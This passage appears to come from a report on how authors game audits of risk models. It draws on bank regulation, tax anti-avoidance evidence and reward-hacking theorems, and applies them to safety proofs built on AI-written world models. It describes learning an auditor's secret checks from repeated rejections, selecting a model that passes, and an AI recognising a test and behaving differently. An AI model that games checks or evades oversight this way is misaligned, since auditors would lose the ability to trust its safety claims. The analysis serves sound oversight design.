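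The auditor never catches a company that knows the draw, but catches one that doesn't in all 30 runs, usually at the company's first or second opportunity to misreport. The amount of misreporting in the second row is still 400 because Burnat and Davidson left out penalties for companies that are caught. The simulation therefore can't show whether detection would make companies more honest.

A more careful company could also misreport less often. If it misreported in only one of the 12 rounds, it would escape a secret random check of four rounds two-thirds of the time. If it misreported in two rounds, it would escape 42% of the time, and in four rounds, only 14%. Secrecy therefore helps deter frequent misreporting, but deterring occasional misreporting depends on the size of the penalty.

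Burnat and Davidson also found a form of misreporting that neither secrecy nor more frequent audits can stop. The auditor has to allow for chance, and a report based on fewer people gets more leeway. For a percentage near 50%, the tolerance is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of people in the report. With 1,000 people this is 0.031, so the auditor catches an error of 0.05. If the company reports on only 100 people, the tolerance grows to 0.098 and the same error passes, even if the auditor checks every round.

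The company now games the amount of evidence behind the report instead of the timing of the error. An auditor can respond by requiring a minimum sample. At 500 people the tolerance is 0.044, and in the simulation an auditor who required at least that many caught the company at the first audit. This requirement would also flag an honest company that had only 100 people to report on.

All of these results are simulated. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to make each kind of misreporting visible and did not fit them to any real platform. For example, the bias of 0.05 is in the range where shrinking the sample changes the outcome. The simulation shows that these loopholes can exist, but it does not measure how often companies use them.

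### How long a secret lasts

The company in the simulation follows a fixed plan and never learns from being caught. An author that can submit many models could use each rejection to work out what the auditor checks.

Suppose a model has seven classes of assumption and the auditor always checks the same three, which it keeps secret. The model's author distorts one class, submits the model, and tries a different class after each rejection. The author needs 1.6 submissions on average, and at most four, to find an unchecked class. The author needs only one such class, so it doesn't have to work out all three that the auditor checks.

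A penalty for each rejection slows this search but may not stop it. The search involves 0.6 rejections on average, so with a penalty of 2, as in the bank example, the author expects to lose 1.2. If the author then saves 0.3 a year, it recovers this loss in four years, provided the list stays the same. Auditors who keep a secret list therefore have to change it from time to time, which makes their checks more like a lottery.

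If the auditor makes a new secret draw for every submission, the author can't use past rejections to predict the next draw. But each submission is another chance to pass by luck. If the auditor draws three of the seven classes each time, a model with one distorted class has a 57% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 92% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Keeping the same draw for resubmissions doesn't solve the problem, because the author can then learn which classes are in it, as with a secret list.

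The auditor can do better by adding checks after each rejection. It might check three classes the first time, those three and three more the second time, and all seven the third time. The chance that a distorted model ever gets through then falls from 92% to about 64%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first attempt, and only a penalty or more checking can reduce it.

These calculations are illustrative, and real auditors may reveal more or less than a plain rejection. A bank supervisor usually has to explain what is wrong with a model, which reveals the secret faster.

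Randomness helps least when the author isn't gaming the check. In the earlier example of the two cooling pumps, the AI made honest mistakes about the failure rate and about independence, and a fixed check on the failure rate let through a false proof from 9% of candidates. Suppose the auditor instead tosses a coin each time to decide which mistake to look for. This catches half of the models with one mistake and all of those with both, so 9% of candidates still get through, and after ten candidates the chance of a false proof is still 61%. The AI isn't weighing the risk of getting caught, so uncertainty doesn't change what it writes. The developer might weigh that risk if each rejected model wasted so much time or money that it made more sense to use better pumps.

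## Does it help to check outcomes, or to take the modeling away from the author?

An auditor can only check the kinds of assumption it has thought of, whether it checks a fixed list, keeps the list secret or draws from it at random. It relies less on such a list if it compares the model's predictions with what happens, writes the model itself, demands a proof that holds under many models, or rejects any choice whose only purpose is to improve the result. Each of these remedies makes some gaming pointless but leaves the author something else to game. Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for everyday events but hardly at all for rare disasters, which are the main worry with advanced AI. A proof that holds under many models looks best suited to an AI-written world model, as long as the developer doesn't decide which models the proof must cover.

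### Counting the bad days

An outcome test compares a model's predictions with what later happens, whatever the model's assumptions. Banks call this backtesting. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own model for trading risk calculates a daily loss limit that its losses should exceed on only one day in 100. It then counts how often losses exceeded the limit in the past 250 trading days, about a year. With an accurate model, this happens 2.5 times on average.

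The bank counts breaches in two ways, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count determines a multiplier on its capital requirement:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

A bank that needs $300 million of capital with four breaches would need $400 million with ten. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

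The supervisor doesn't have to know why the limit was too low. A calm data window, a generous correlation assumption and an omitted risk can all cause too many breaches, so a bank gains nothing by switching from one to another if its limit stays just as low.

But one year contains few bad days, so luck matters a lot. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the odds, assuming that each day is independent of the others:

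| How often losses really exceed the limit | Expected breaches | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A bank that exceeds its limit twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of escaping any penalty in a given year. A stricter test would punish too many accurate models. If a single breach were enough to fail, 92% of accurate models would fail. The Committee concluded that no single cutoff works, so it uses three zones.

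In practice, breaches come in clusters. Accurate models would produce about 0.6 breaches per bank each quarter. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) reports an average of 0.08 from 2002 to 2006, 1.64 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.18 from 2010 to 2012. A supervisor looking at the backtests in 2006 would have thought the banks were too cautious.

The crisis alone could explain the jump in 2007, but not why some banks had more breaches than others. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks exceed their own reported limits substantially more often in the quarter after their equity capital falls. The effect was strongest when risk to the whole financial system was high and at banks with large trading businesses. Backtesting, which was already in force, did not stop banks from underreporting risk when they had the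 most to gain.

### What the count leaves out

The backtest counts a loss of one dollar above the limit the same as a loss of $500 million above it, so a bank that wants to pass can take risks that the count doesn't reflect. Suppose the bank sells insurance against an event that happens on one trading day in 250 and would cost it $500 million. The insurance adds about one breach a year, so a bank with an otherwise accurate model will probably stay in the green zone.

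The backtest also covers only one day, while the capital requirement depends on what a bank could lose over the longer periods it might need to sell its positions. The Committee considers a longer test impractical because banks change their positions too much during a longer period. A bank could therefore make its one-day limit accurate and still choose assumptions that understate how losses build up over several weeks.

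The Basel rules have a separate outcome test for risks that a model leaves out. Each day, the bank calculates the profit or loss that its risk model can account for and compares it with the result of fully revaluing the same positions. If the model omits something that moves prices, the two series diverge. A trading desk must switch to the regulator's standardized method if the rank correlation between them falls below 0.7 over 250 days, or if their distributions differ too much. This test can reveal an omission that no supervisor has thought of, but only if the omitted risk moved prices during the year. It would not catch a model that ignores the possible collapse of a fixed exchange rate, for example, until the collapse happened.

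Larger penalties would help in some cases. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) shows that a regulator can get banks to report honestly by penalizing losses that were unlikely under the model the bank reported. In an example with invented figures, a bank with safe loans could earn $10 million without using its own model, and a bank with risky loans could earn $9 million. The regulator lets any bank that reports low risk keep $10.53 million if its losses are low and nothing if they are high. A bank that reports high risk keeps $9 million either way.

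The safe bank has a 95% chance of low losses, so it expects $10 million from an honest report. If the risky bank has an 80% chance of low losses, it would expect only $8.42 million from posing as safe, so it tells the truth. With a 90% chance, it would expect $9.47 million from posing as safe and would lie. The penalty works only if the two models' predictions differ enough.

Penalizing banks based on outcomes can fail completely if the models make the same predictions about ordinary losses and differ only on losses large enough to bankrupt the bank. By the time the regulator can tell that the bank's model was too optimistic, the bank has no money left to pay a penalty. Colliard proves that the regulator can then achieve the ideal result only by rescuing some failed banks that had reported high risk. Without rescues, it has to require more capital than would otherwise be ideal or leave extra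 profit to banks that report high risk. A developer whose AI system caused a catastrophe might also be unable to pay a fine.

### Thirty thousand years without an accident

Suppose a safety specification allows a disaster with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per year. If the true probability is exactly that, the chance of *n* years without a disaster is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the system is at least this safe, an auditor needs enough disaster-free years to bring that chance down to 5%:

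n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

If one disaster happens during the test, the auditor needs about 47,000 years.

A developer could try to save time by running 30,000 copies of the system for one year. This works only if the copies fail independently and the year is typical. If a once-in-a-century heat wave would make every copy fail, a test in a mild year won't reveal that weakness, however many copies are running. The auditor must still assume independence and choose a data window, and an outcome test was supposed to make such choices irrelevant.

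Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the calculation above, the confidence in that bound is about 63%, and the car would need three million miles without an intervention to reach 95%. They also warn that the result might not last, because people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. An AI system might also recognize the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did.

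Outcome tests are much more useful for frequent events than for rare ones. Fuel meters in European cars reveal the gap between official and real consumption because every trip adds data. An auditor could test parts of a world model this way. If the model of a chemical plant predicts the temperature once a minute, the auditor gets more than half a million comparisons a year. These would expose many ordinary mistakes, but not a wrong assumption about a power cut that hasn't happened.

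### A limit on observed harm

A regulator can also step in whenever observed harm passes a limit, without testing any predictions. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) compares this approach with randomized checks in a computer simulation of 80 firms. Each firm learns by trial and error which of seven strategies gives the highest payoff. The strategies range from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly, and include exploiting loopholes.

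He started with precise, machine-readable rules that never changed. A redesigned version adjusted the rules over time, randomized part of the auditing and added a limit based on a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm, all with the same expected number of audits. Harm to consumers, measured on an index, fell from 0.202 to 0.177. He then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, using a smaller set of runs:

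| Design | Harm | Share of firms using loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.177 | 12.8% |
| Without randomized checks | 0.179 | 12.5% |
| Without the limit on harm | 0.197 | 11.9% |
| More audits instead | 0.196 | 11.9% |

Removing the limit raised harm by 0.020, ten times as much as removing the randomized checks. With the complete design, loophole use rose from 11.4% under the fixed rules to 12.6% in the main runs. Harm still fell because other damaging strategies became less common.

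He chose the profits, costs and harms of each strategy in the simulation by hand and did not fit them to any industry. The simulated firms also choose how to behave, not how to model a risk. The result depends on the regulator being able to see harm as it builds up, so it applies better to an AI system that makes many small mistakes than to one that might make a single disastrous one. A firm facing such a limit would have a reason to shift toward harm that is hard to measure or to trace to the firm.

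### When the regulator writes the model

An author can't game assumptions that someone else has chosen. Under the Basel rules, a trading desk that fails its tests must fall back on the standardized method, whose assumptions the bank doesn't choose. The Federal Reserve likewise uses its own models in its stress tests.

Banks can still choose assets whose risk the regulator's model understates, as some did under the leverage ratio. An industry can also lobby for lenient assumptions. European regulators, not carmakers, set the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids, and that assumption produced a far larger error than the new test did for ordinary cars.

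A regulator can also write a bad model without anyone gaming it. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, examines a stress-test model that an American regulator used to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance a large share of the country's mortgages. The paper calls the test "a spectacular failure". The regulator never updated the part of the model that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform, and its scenario for falling house prices was too mild. The government had to take control of both companies in 2008.

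A bank probably knows more about its own loans than a regulator does and has business reasons to keep its model current. Taking the modeling away from the bank stops the gaming but also loses that knowledge.

Requiring banks to use a regulator's model also makes their mistakes more likely to coincide. Suppose ten banks write their own models, and each has a 10% chance of missing a certain risk. If their mistakes are independent, one bank will miss it on average, but there is almost no chance that all ten will. If they all use a regulator's model with the same 10% chance of missing the risk, the average is still one bank, but there is a 10% chance that all ten will miss it. Real banks share data and methods, so the difference would be smaller, but the risk of shared mistakes is still the main drawback of what Barr called a model monoculture.

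Taking the modeling away from the developer helps with AI-written world models in a way it doesn't in banking, because it can stop developers from selecting a model that passes. In the two-pump cooling example, a developer who could submit up to ten AI-written models had an 88% chance of getting a false safety proof. If the developer had to use a single model written by an auditor's AI, the chance would be 19%, even if that AI were no better at modeling than the developer's.

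The developer might then adapt the plant to the model. If it could see that the auditor's model treated the pumps as independent, it could save money by running both from one power supply, and the proof would still succeed. The auditor can prevent some of this by having the AI write the model only after the developer has finalized the design. Any later change to the plant would require a new model.

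### Rival models that the author keeps to itself

Instead of writing a model, an auditor could ask to see every model the author has. A bank may use its best model to decide what to buy and show its supervisor a more flattering one. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show that demanding both can backfire because the bank may respond by not building the better model.

In their example, a bank with $1 of debt can invest $1 in a project whose result depends on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in. If the project fails in situation 1, 2 or 3, the bank can't fully repay its lenders, so shareholders sometimes gain from a project that loses money overall.

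| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Expected gain for everyone together | −$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.60 |
| Expected gain for shareholders | −$0.17 | $0.22 | −$0.08 | $0.60 |

Situations 2 and 3 differ because the bank's other assets are worth more in situation 3, so its shareholders have more to lose.

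The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a crude one that shows only whether the bank is in situation 1. The regulator lets it invest when the expected gain for everyone is positive. If the regulator sees every model and the bank builds the detailed one, the bank may invest only in situation 4, which gives shareholders an average of $0.15. If it builds only the crude model, it may invest in situations 2, 3 and 4, because the average gain across them is positive. Shareholders then get an average of $0.185, so the bank builds only the crude model. The average gain for everyone is $0.05.

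If the regulator promises not to look, the bank builds both models. It shows the regulator the crude one and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in situation 3. It still invests in situation 2, which leaves society worse off overall, but the average gain doubles to $0.10.

Sometimes, though, the regulator should look at everything. If the bank owes only $0.80, its shareholders gain less from a failed project, and it builds the detailed model even if the regulator will see it. The average gain for everyone is then $0.15, the best possible result. In general, Leitner and Yilmaz find that close monitoring is best when a bank has either a lot or very little to gain from better information, and that the regulator should look less often in between.

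The bank in this example avoids finding out something that its regulator could use against it, rather than picking a flattering assumption from several it has studied. A check on the bank's models can't detect this, because the better model doesn't exist.

The result suggests that requiring AI developers to hand over every world model they discard could help or do harm. If the rule led a developer to generate two models instead of 50, it would help, because trying many models makes a false proof likely. But the developer might also skip a study of what the two pumps have in common, since it would have to show the auditor a bad result. An auditor could avoid this by commissioning rival models itself. Leitner and Yilmaz find that banks produce more information when better public models exist, because they then gain less from staying ignorant.

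### Proving safety under every model in a set

An auditor with several rival models doesn't have to decide which is right. It can require the author to prove that the system is safe under all of them. The risk that counts is then the highest one that any model in the set gives:

reported risk = the maximum of risk(m) over every model m in the set

In the pump example, the safety limit on the probability that both pumps fail together is 0.00001. The developer might say that the pumps never fail from a shared cause, which gives a probability of 0.000001. But suppose the agreed set contains every model in which shared causes account for between 0% and 10% of each pump's failures. At 10%, the probability is about 0.0001, ten times the limit. Arguing for 0% doesn't help the developer, because the proof must hold for every model in the set.

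A worst-case rule also deals with many small distortions, such as the seven 5% tilts that together cut a bank's reported risk by about 30%. The auditor sets each assumption to the unfavorable end of its 5% range, so an author gains nothing by tilting it within that range. However, an honest author's reported risk rises by about 41%, since 1.05 to the seventh power is about 1.41. A safe system may fail the audit because the rule assumes that all seven assumptions are wrong in the same direction, which is very unlikely.

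The dispute then shifts to which models the set should include. The pumps pass if the set assumes that at most 0.9% of failures come from shared causes and fail if it goes up to 1%, so the developer has a strong reason to argue for a narrow range. But that argument is easier to monitor than a choice buried in a long model. To pass, the developer would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the range from 0% to 10%, and removing only the worst model would hardly change the result.

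The Basel rule that makes a bank use its worst 12 months of data is a small version of this idea, but it covers only crises that have already happened.

A set can also be too narrow because every model in it leaves out the same thing. If an AI generates 1,000 models of the plant and none includes a flood, a proof that holds for all 1,000 does not cover floods. Using the worst case therefore removes the reward for gaming assumptions that vary across the set, but somebody still has to decide which assumptions vary.

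Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety proof to use either a set of world models or a distribution that gives each model a probability. With a distribution, the author can game the probabilities. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 95% to the model with no shared causes and 5% to the one with 10% shared causes. The average probability that both pumps fail is then about 0.000006, which is within the limit, although the second model on its own exceeds the limit tenfold. The average would exceed the limit if the second model had a probability above about 9%.

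The researchers propose building a distribution by having AI systems learn many possible causal models from data and give more weight to those that fit better. This should help wherever the data fit some models better than others. But for a disaster that has never happened, the weights depend mostly on the AI's prior assumptions.

One proposal for people and other highly complex systems is to list what might happen without giving probabilities. The model specifies a range of possible behavior for each person, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every combination. For example, a self-driving car might have to be safe if any pedestrian steps into the road at any speed up to three meters per second. This avoids estimating how often pedestrians do this, but someone still has to choose the maximum speed, and a runner can exceed three meters per second.

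At the top two levels of the researchers' scale, people would no longer set the boundary. But even models derived from the laws of physics need facts that physics alone can't provide, such as the state of the human cells that a new molecule might poison. Proving safety in every possible world would remove the need to choose which worlds to include, but without a world model, a proof can cover only the system's outputs for given inputs, not their effects. It could show that a medical AI never recommends more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but not that the patient will be unharmed.

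For most uses, people will have to agree on a set of models. The developer has the most to gain from a narrow set, so it should not have the final say. An auditor could let outside experts nominate models and require the developer to give evidence for excluding any of them. Critics would probably nominate some absurd models, and including them all might make every useful system fail. But including too many models leads to delay and extra cost without producing a false proof.

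### Rules against the purpose of a choice

Tax law has another way to deal with schemes that nobody listed in advance, called a general anti-avoidance rule. It lets a tax authority deny the benefit of a transaction that has no substantial purpose except to save tax, even if the transaction follows the letter of every other rule.

In the earlier pricing example, the bank risked no penalty when it gamed a fourth kind of assumption the auditor hadn't listed. A general rule creates some risk of a penalty for gaming any kind of assumption, including those nobody has thought of yet. The auditor still has to notice the gaming, but can then act without first changing the rules.

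There is some evidence that such rules work. In *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2024) found that companies' tax avoidance fell significantly in countries that adopted or strengthened such a rule. It fell more among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer has to prove that a transaction is legitimate. Because the study measured companies' overall tax avoidance rather than their use of particular schemes, the fall would be hard to explain if companies had simply switched schemes.

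*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) also found less tax avoidance among 517 Chinese companies after China introduced such a rule in 2008. This evidence is weaker because China overhauled the rest of its corporate tax law at the same time.

Companies have a reason to make their arrangements look genuine when a rule tests the purpose of those arrangements. Some European countries tax the profits that a multinational keeps in a low-tax subsidiary, but exempt subsidiaries with real business activity. Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026) found in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* that the affected multinationals increased the share of their new subsidiaries in low-tax countries by 28% after a 2006 court ruling forced countries to add this exemption.

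They also studied companies that first came under such rules, including the exemption, after a 2016 EU directive. These companies spent more on staff in their existing low-tax subsidiaries but did not invest more in buildings or equipment there. Staff costs fell at related subsidiaries in high-tax countries. The companies seem to have met the test partly by moving payroll from high-tax to low-tax subsidiaries, which is cheaper than moving a factory.

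Broad rules may also discourage honest business. *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, by Cowx and Kerr, examines general anti-avoidance rules and two more specific kinds. Growth in foreign investment fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points in countries that adopted them, compared with countries that had not yet done so. A measure that excludes investment existing only on paper gave similar results, so the rules seem to have reduced some real activity. Courts can also object to vague rules, as Poland's constitutional court did in 2004 when it struck down the country's first general anti-avoidance rule.

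He's simulation gives vague rules some support. Vague rules that never changed produced a harm index of 0.175, compared with 0.202 for precise ones, and did about as well as the complete anti-gaming design. But the result partly reflects He's assumptions that precise rules help firms adjust faster and copy one another's profitable strategies more often.

A bank supervisor could adopt a similar rule and reject any modeling choice that lowers the reported risk and has no other good justification. The rule would suit banks better than AI systems, because an AI may choose a flattering assumption by mistake, as in the pump example.

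For an AI author, the rule would have to concern the effect of an assumption instead. If varying an assumption showed that the safety proof depended on it, the developer would have to justify the assumption or stop relying on the proof. This burden on the developer fits the tax evidence, but a written justification should not be enough, since a language model can easily produce a plausible one for almost any assumption. The developer of the pump system should have to provide something harder to fake, such as wiring diagrams and a test in which an inspector cuts the power to one pump and checks that the other keeps running.

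## Is there a proof that no audit regime escapes?

Nobody seems to have proved that gaming survives every possible set of checks. Several theorems point that way, but each assumes part of what such a proof would have to show, and other results describe regimes that would escape. The strong version of the displacement claim needs three premises:

- Some class of assumptions always goes unchecked.
- Gaming at least one unchecked class always costs the author less than meeting the requirement honestly.
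- The author finds that class.

If any of these fails, the claim fails too. In the earlier pricing example, an auditor who checked all three listed classes still didn't prevent gaming through a fourth, because gaming it cost the bank 0.55 and honesty cost 0.6. The fourth class would have been harmless, even unchecked, if gaming it had cost 0.65 or if the bank had also overlooked it.

The theorems that favor the claim mostly show how much damage an author can do once something goes unchecked. (Burnat and Davidson also prove that a company can evade any fixed audit schedule that relies on one statistical threshold, but they say this is no general impossibility result.)

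### What the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a measure that covers only some of them. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score the system only on the first two. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

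Suppose each attribute starts at 5, which uses up the whole allowance and gives a total value of 20. A system that maximizes revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 each for those two and 0 for diversity and well-being. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The loss stops there because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot that keeps maximizing an incomplete measure can otherwise push total value below any level. This requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that trade-offs keep getting worse, so that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

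In an audit, the omitted attributes correspond to the accuracy of assumptions that nobody checks. Some of these assumptions can be wrong only by a limited amount. For example, a bank can't report a default probability below zero, so it can understate a loan's default probability by at most its true value. The error from leaving an entire kind of disaster out of a model has no such limit.

The theorem assumes a measure that omits something, so it doesn't prove that something always goes unchecked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, without proof, that listing everything people care about is intractable.

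They also describe ways out. If the robot can improve the scored attributes while leaving everything else unchanged, every gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot has to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. If the person can also replace the measure at short intervals, the robot eventually reaches the best possible state, even though each measure covers only two attributes. The person picks the attribute where a little more of the limited resource would do the most good and the one where it would do the least. By analogy, an auditor who could check only two classes at a time might succeed by rotating them if the author left the other classes alone in the meantime, but under displacement the author changes the classes that aren't being checked.

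Later work on AI agents by Wang and Huang also assumes incomplete coverage, taking as an axiom that an evaluation covers fewer qualities than the task has. They compare patching one loophole after another to the whack-a-mole of regulatory arbitrage, but their proof gives no reason to expect another loophole once an evaluation covers everything. Their result that coverage shrinks toward zero as agents get more tools holds only if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

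Maximizing an imperfect measure doesn't always do harm, either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Suppose a developer picks the world model that reports the highest safety margin, and the reported margin is the true margin plus an error. If both follow independent bell curves, the real share of a very high reported margin is about

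variance of true margins ÷ (variance of true margins + variance of errors)

If true margins have twice the variance of the errors, two-thirds of a very high reported margin is real. The developer overstates the system's safety but still ends up with a safer system.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to cases where the error depends on the true value. With normal distributions, the result usually stays benign. In a contrasting example, errors are occasionally enormous and tend to be largest when the true value is low. The highest scores then consist almost entirely of error, and the true value falls toward its minimum as the score rises. An auditor should therefore worry most about classes where an assumption can be wrong by a huge amount.

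### Measures that are safe to maximize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test, calling a measure unhackable if a higher score can never go with a worse result. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no higher-scoring choice of rooms is worse for the owner. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single rewarded room.

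That safety disappears if the robot can also randomize. Suppose it cleans all three rooms on six randomly chosen days out of ten and does nothing on the other four. If it is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, it scores an average of 1.2 a day and is worth 1.8 to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen every day scores 1 but is worth 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. When the robot can use any randomized plan, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks all plans exactly as the true goal does or gives every plan the same score. Restricting the robot to plans that score close to the maximum doesn't help.

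However, if the robot has only a finite list of plans, they prove that other unhackable measures always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that their proof needs. The condition rules out lists where every plan amounts to a blend of the same two.

The result for randomized plans shows that a harmful plan exists, but it does not show that the robot will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. Under that definition, a measure counts as hackable because a dishwashing robot could score badly on it by solving climate change instead.

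*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. The measure must correlate with the true goal under some ordinary behavior, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only if maximizing the measure gives a worse result than that behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its repaired measures are not hackable by a standard of this kind. Whether an audit regime escapes therefore depends partly on how much gaming the standard allows.

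*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the strict test to world models. A model is exploitable if it ranks one plan above another that is actually better. If the AI can choose from all possible plans, every world model that doesn't rank them in their true order is exploitable, unless all plans are equally good in the model or in reality. With a finite list of plans, there is always an unhackable measure other than the true goal, but the paper shows that world models may have no such alternative.

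But the paper also proves that a small error in the model can't cause a large reversal if the AI doesn't plan too far ahead. Let δ be the most by which the model can misstate the probability of what follows any action, and let each step of a plan be worth between 0 and 1. A reversal counts as large if the model prefers the wrong plan by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. No large reversal can happen if the planning horizon is at most

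H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If ε is 1, the value of one perfect step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that is wrong by at most 1% is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and one that is wrong by at most 0.01% is safe for 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires an error bound a hundred times smaller.

This is a partial escape, because it holds whichever assumption caused the error. But someone has to vouch for δ in every situation the system could meet. The proof also assumes that the model and the world have the same situations and actions.

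### A risk limit that does not restrain the trader

Armstrong and Brigo (2017) prove in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that two standard limits on risk in banking can fail completely. One is a limit on value at risk, and the other is a limit on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The Basel Committee endorsed expected shortfall in 2012 and 2013. The trader in Armstrong and Brigo's model has limited liability, which means that he loses at most his job and reputation, however much the bank loses.

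Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and the market pays 2 cents for each dollar of insurance against it. The trader sells $1 billion of insurance and collects $20 million. The worst 1% of outcomes are 100 cases out of 10,000. In one of them the disaster happens and the bank loses $980 million after counting the premium. In each of the other 99 it gains $20 million, so its average result across the 100 cases is a gain of $10 million. By this measure the trade has no risk, and selling ten times as much insurance would raise the average gain tenfold.

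The trick works at the 1% level whenever the market pays more than 100 times the true odds. The 2017 theorem assumes that traders can buy and sell any payoff in any amount at a fixed price, and that the market pays ever higher multiples of the true odds for ever rarer disasters. The standard Black–Scholes model of option prices generally has both features, but real markets only partly resemble it.

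*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) considers more realistic markets, where traders can't buy every payoff. If asset returns follow a bell curve, a trader would need an unrealistically high ratio of return to risk to get around a 1% limit. For options on the S&P 500 share index, the limit is useless under some reasonable models of rare losses, but this depends heavily on which model the risk manager picks. The probability of a disaster is therefore another assumption to check.

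Armstrong and Brigo also identify limits that do work, which count large losses more than proportionally. For example, a bank could limit the average squared loss. With losses measured in millions of dollars, the average squared loss on the trade above is 980² ÷ 10,000, or about 96. Under a limit of 100, the trader could sell hardly any more cover, because doubling the amount sold quadruples the average squared loss. They prove that reasonable limits of this kind work in any market that offers no riskless profit. Their results therefore support choosing a better limit, and don't show that every limit fails. Because the results concern trades rather than assumptions, they support displacement inside a model only by analogy.

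### If the list is finite

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an auditor who knows every class and has the capacity to check them all can stop all gaming. Under the pricing rule, the auditor only has to check each class often enough that gaming it leaves an author no better off than honesty would. If authors differ in how much they lose when caught, the auditor can set the audit rates high enough to deter those who would lose the least.

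If the budget is too small for that, the auditor has to choose what to check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give a simple rule: spend the next dollar wherever it deters the most valuable gaming. But the rule assumes there is no displacement, meaning that when the auditor checks a class more, authors who game it either continue or stop, and never switch to another class. If authors can switch, the rule holds only for small changes, and the auditor has to recalculate after each one.

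Suppose there are nine classes and eight banks, and each bank can game two of the classes. Five banks can game default rates or one other class, which differs for each bank. The other three can each game a different pair from the data window, the time horizon and definitions. The auditor can make at most three classes unprofitable to game.

The best three classes to check are the data window, the time horizon and definitions, which stops three banks. This leaves default rates unchecked, although more banks can game them than any other class. Checking default rates and two of the other classes those banks use stops only two banks, because the other three switch to unchecked classes.

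In a larger case, the best choice can be extremely hard to find. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's proof, each bank can game two classes. It saves 1 by gaming and loses 2 if caught, so it stops only if the auditor checks both classes at a rate of at least 50%. A budget of *k*/2 covers *k* classes at that rate. If each class is a dot and each bank is a line joining its two classes, the auditor has to pick the *k* dots with the most lines between them.

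Computer scientists call this the densest *k*-subgraph problem. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most experts believe there is none. With 40 classes and a budget for 20, there are about 138 billion possible choices. Under standard assumptions, even getting close to the best choice is hard in the worst case. With only a few classes, a computer can find the best choice.

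The difficulty comes from the fixed budget. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the best choice becomes easy to compute if the auditor can buy any number of checks at a set price. Checks on a bank's two classes reinforce each other. Standard methods can use this when there is no cap, because the auditor never has to drop one class to add another.

Suppose that stopping a bank is worth 1 and covering a class costs 0.9. Covering the data window, the time horizon and definitions costs 2.7 and stops three banks, so it is worthwhile. Covering default rates and the five classes paired with them costs 5.4 and stops five banks, so the auditor leaves them alone. At a price of 0.8, it would cover all nine classes. (The shortcut works only if the auditor values deterrence alone. It fails if the auditor also gets credit for catching banks that continue to game.)

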